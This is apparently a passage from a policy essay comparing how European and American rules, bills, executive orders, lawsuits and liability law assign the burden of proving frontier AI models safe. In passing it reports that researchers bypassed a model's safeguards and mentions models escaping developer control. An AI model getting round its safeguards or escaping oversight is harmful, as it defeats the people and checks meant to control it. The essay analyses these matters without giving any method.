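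| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | The developer supplies a risk assessment and undergoes tests | Government or licensed testers | No unacceptable risk | Some uses wait 60 to 90 days |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit, November 2026 | The plaintiffs: the companies are breaking the law | A California judge | Depends on the order they seek | Development continues |
| Strict liability | The victim: harm and its cause, and often a defect | A court | Usually more likely than not | The product is already on sale |

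### Rules in force in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring providers to show safety in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and make sure that people can oversee it. In most high-risk areas, the provider checks its own compliance, though an outside body checks some products, including many medical devices. A provider may also conclude that a system on the Act's high-risk list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task. The provider must record its reasons, but a regulator has to find the system before it can dispute them.

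These checks were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products. Companies including Airbus and Mistral had asked for more time because the technical standards they were meant to follow were not ready. Their complaint is fair under any rule that requires providers to show safety, since a provider can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard.

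The Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", or danger on a large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but these extra duties remain unless it convinces the Commission. It therefore bears the burden of persuasion only over whether the extra duties apply. It does not need the Commission's approval to release the model, though the Commission can later demand stronger safeguards or a withdrawal.

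California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. SB 1047, the stronger bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden these developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

SB 53 creates a burden of production, which a company can meet without being candid. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document for SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its own use. He doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Even so, a published report gives outsiders something to check, and he says reports by Anthropic and OpenAI have often revealed embarrassing or alarming things.

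### A voluntary framework and a compulsory order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on their hacking abilities. The order says it does not authorise any licensing requirement. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's senior economic advisers, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", but the order left this out, according to the legal website Just Security.

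Under the framework, nobody formally had to prove anything, and release was the default. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that it could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5, which was on public sale, and Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

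The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic had been free to offer the models abroad by default, but the notice required it to stop immediately unless it got permission.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter's legal basis is uncertain. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence work for a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology. The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, so access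 may eventually give them much of the technology.

Rozenshtein (2026), writing in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* the day before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because existing controls had not traditionally covered it. On 23 June a legal technology company sued to challenge the order.

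The evidence reportedly came from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had found only a few minor software weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

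Sacks and Anthropic could both be right about what the researchers did, since they disagree mostly about how much it mattered. If other models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 would have given little protection. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict those other models. This suggests either that officials had evidence of a danger specific to Fable 5, or that danger was not their only reason. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, so outsiders had reason to suspect other motives but no way to check.

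Commerce could impose the order without first persuading anyone, but Anthropic then had to persuade Commerce without a published standard to meet. On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", wording that fits a show-safety rule. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate over future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

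An anonymous White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after release. The official's defence has some force, because a government can't spend weeks proving its case if criminals could exploit a fault within hours. But urgency justifies only a short suspension. Federal judges can issue emergency orders without hearing the other side, normally for no more than 14 days, and anyone who wants a longer order has to justify it at a hearing. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and Commerce never had to justify its order in public.

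The order also changed what "voluntary" meant for other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a general release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that these steps together amount to a licence. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use secret standards to favour a friendly company or to demand changes in a model's output. The administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, and in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered. A developer may therefore have to satisfy the government without knowing what standards it must meet.

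American free-speech law could eventually shift the burden of proof back to the government. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is not protected speech. Nobody knows whether this reasoning extends to AI. Vagle thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but would build similar protections into any licensing system for them (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026).

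### Bills that would let the government stop a model

In October 2026 Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. No other part of the government could halt a model by itself.

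Under the draft, Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale, based on the public evidence. The Commerce Department would have needed to show that one method of bypassing the safeguards threatened $1 billion in damage, even though other models could reportedly do the same work. The July break-in at Hugging Face would not have been enough by itself either, though a judge might have intervened if officials could show that the next such attack would be much worse.

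The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that SB 53 uses similar figures. But in the California law they determine which dangers a company must plan for and report, whereas in Anthropic's draft they determine when the government may act. A high threshold does little harm in a reporting law, because it spares companies from writing about trivial risks, but in a law about stopping models it leaves the public exposed to every danger below it.

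The word "imminent" may restrict the government more than the figures do. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of helping someone kill a million people over the next five years, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, yet a judge might well decide that the danger was not imminent. The muddled biology tests described at the beginning would almost certainly not be enough to stop a release under this draft.

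Anthropic told reporters that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described a stricter policy that month. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the government to block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", as it does with aircraft. If the evidence about a model is inconclusive, the policy in Amodei's essay would keep it off the market, while the company's draft would allow its release.

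Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers could pay their own evaluators under the draft bill. The draft forbids tying the payment to the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, a step many Democrats oppose.

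The requirement to go to court is the best part of the draft, because it would prevent another order like the 12 June order. Congress could keep it and still choose a lower threshold. Congress could also let Commerce suspend a model for a few days in an emergency and then require officials to prove their case to a judge.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, sets a similar standard but gives the decision to the commerce secretary. The secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That would be faster than going to a judge, but the secretary would be deciding whether the government's own evidence was good enough. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would require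 developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems, without which neither the secretary nor a judge could do much.

The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 would set the opposite default. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to give the Energy Department their code, training data and weights for testing on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would be fined $1 million a day. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes this as testing and approval, and quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says only that deployment would depend on compliance. If the department needs only to finish its tests, developers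 have a burden of production and can release a model that tests poorly. If it must also approve the model, developers have to persuade the department, and the bill would need a standard for approval. Blumenthal defends the bill by arguing that companies have rushed unsafe products to market with too little testing, which supports compulsory tests more clearly than it supports a veto.

### Amodei's plan of November 2026

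*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes federal rules that would apply before a model is released. A developer would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training as well as release. InfoCom, a Greek business site, explains in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that this power would cover a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards.

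This plan puts more of the burden on developers than Anthropic's October draft does. Officials would only have to show that the safeguards had fallen behind, not that a disaster was imminent. Amodei also wants a federal law to let states go further in most areas, although the October draft would override some of their rules.

The plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to help build its successors. Nobody has to prove anything to start or end the wait. Like the 180-day limit in the American drug law of 1938, the wait gives others time to object, and it is useful only if someone uses the time to learn about the model. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

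*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published on the conservative site HotAir, argues that self-interest is behind the testing rules. It says many organisations that might do the testing have ties to Anthropic or its investors, so the rules would give the company power over its competitors. This is a good reason to bar testers with financial ties to any developer, but it doesn't show that testing is unnecessary. President Trump had made a different objection in September, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them.

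Others think the plan is too weak. The blogger thezvi supports the tests but points out that the big laboratories already run them, and that nothing happens after a bad result unless the law says what must happen. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who is working with Senator Bernie Sanders on a permanent ban on superintelligence. Under such a ban, no safety case would be good enough, but someone would still have to prove whether a particular system was capable enough to count as superintelligence. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

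### Asking a court to halt development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the case does not affect existing products.

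The plaintiffs have the burden of proof, and they must first show that they may sue at all. Under the California law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the nonprofits claim in their complaint that they diverted resources from other work to deal with AI's dangers. That could be enough, since the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a medical association in 2023.

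The plaintiffs could ask for an order that lasts until the trial. California judges then consider how likely the plaintiffs are to win, and whether they would suffer more without the order than the companies would with it. A strong case on one point can make up for a weaker case on the other, much as a larger possible harm lowers the probability needed in the earlier threshold calculation. The plaintiffs would still need some real prospect of winning, however severe the possible harm. For a permanent order, they would have to prove at trial that the companies' conduct is unlawful and likely to continue.

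The complaint cites recent attacks by AI agents and warnings from the companies' own leaders. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Under the civil standard of more likely than not, the plaintiffs could try to prove that the companies are probably creating an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. They need not prove that a catastrophe will probably happen, so Amodei's figure is still useful to them. But he was estimating how AI as a whole will turn out, which is weak evidence about whether one company's next model is a nuisance. The attacks are more specific evidence, though they support an order about testing and security better than a halt to all new models.

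In their press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, the plaintiffs ask the court to act "before disaster strikes". A court can do that, but judges are usually reluctant to stop an entire industry based on a forecast. This judge would also have to decide what evidence would justify letting development resume.

State governments have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users, seeking to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. The states would first have to prove that OpenAI had broken the law. If they did and won the order, the burden would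 shift to OpenAI to show that its models were aligned before it could continue.

### Paying for harm without proof of fault

Strict liability avoids the argument over who must justify a release. The developer may release a system without proving it safe, but if the system injures someone, the developer pays even if it was careful. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is hard for an outsider when the company holds the records and experts disagree about what reasonable care is.

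Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. On average it prevents $40 million in damage, so a company that expected to pay for the whole accident would buy it. A company with only $300 million could lose no more than that before going bankrupt, so the safeguard would save it just $12 million on average, and it would do better to take the risk. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring insurance, but no insurer could cover an epidemic that killed millions.

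Some American proposals would still base liability on fault. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would treat AI systems as products, though Reason reports that it would make developers liable for failing to exercise reasonable care. Amodei also favours liability based on fault, and would not let a company escape it merely by obeying safety regulations. A careful developer would therefore owe nothing for accidents that care could not prevent, and victims would bear those losses.

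The European Union is going further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the damage, a defect and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective. This resembles Solum's suggestion for the company that shredded its files. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company then has to prove the opposite.

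European discrimination law already reverses the burden in a similar way. A rejected job applicant only has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. An employer that relied on screening software would need to know how the software treats different groups, which would be a reason to ask the developer for test results before buying it.

In most member states, the directive lets a company avoid paying compensation if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. The developer of a new kind of AI model may often be able to prove this, and the people the model injured would then bear the losses themselves.
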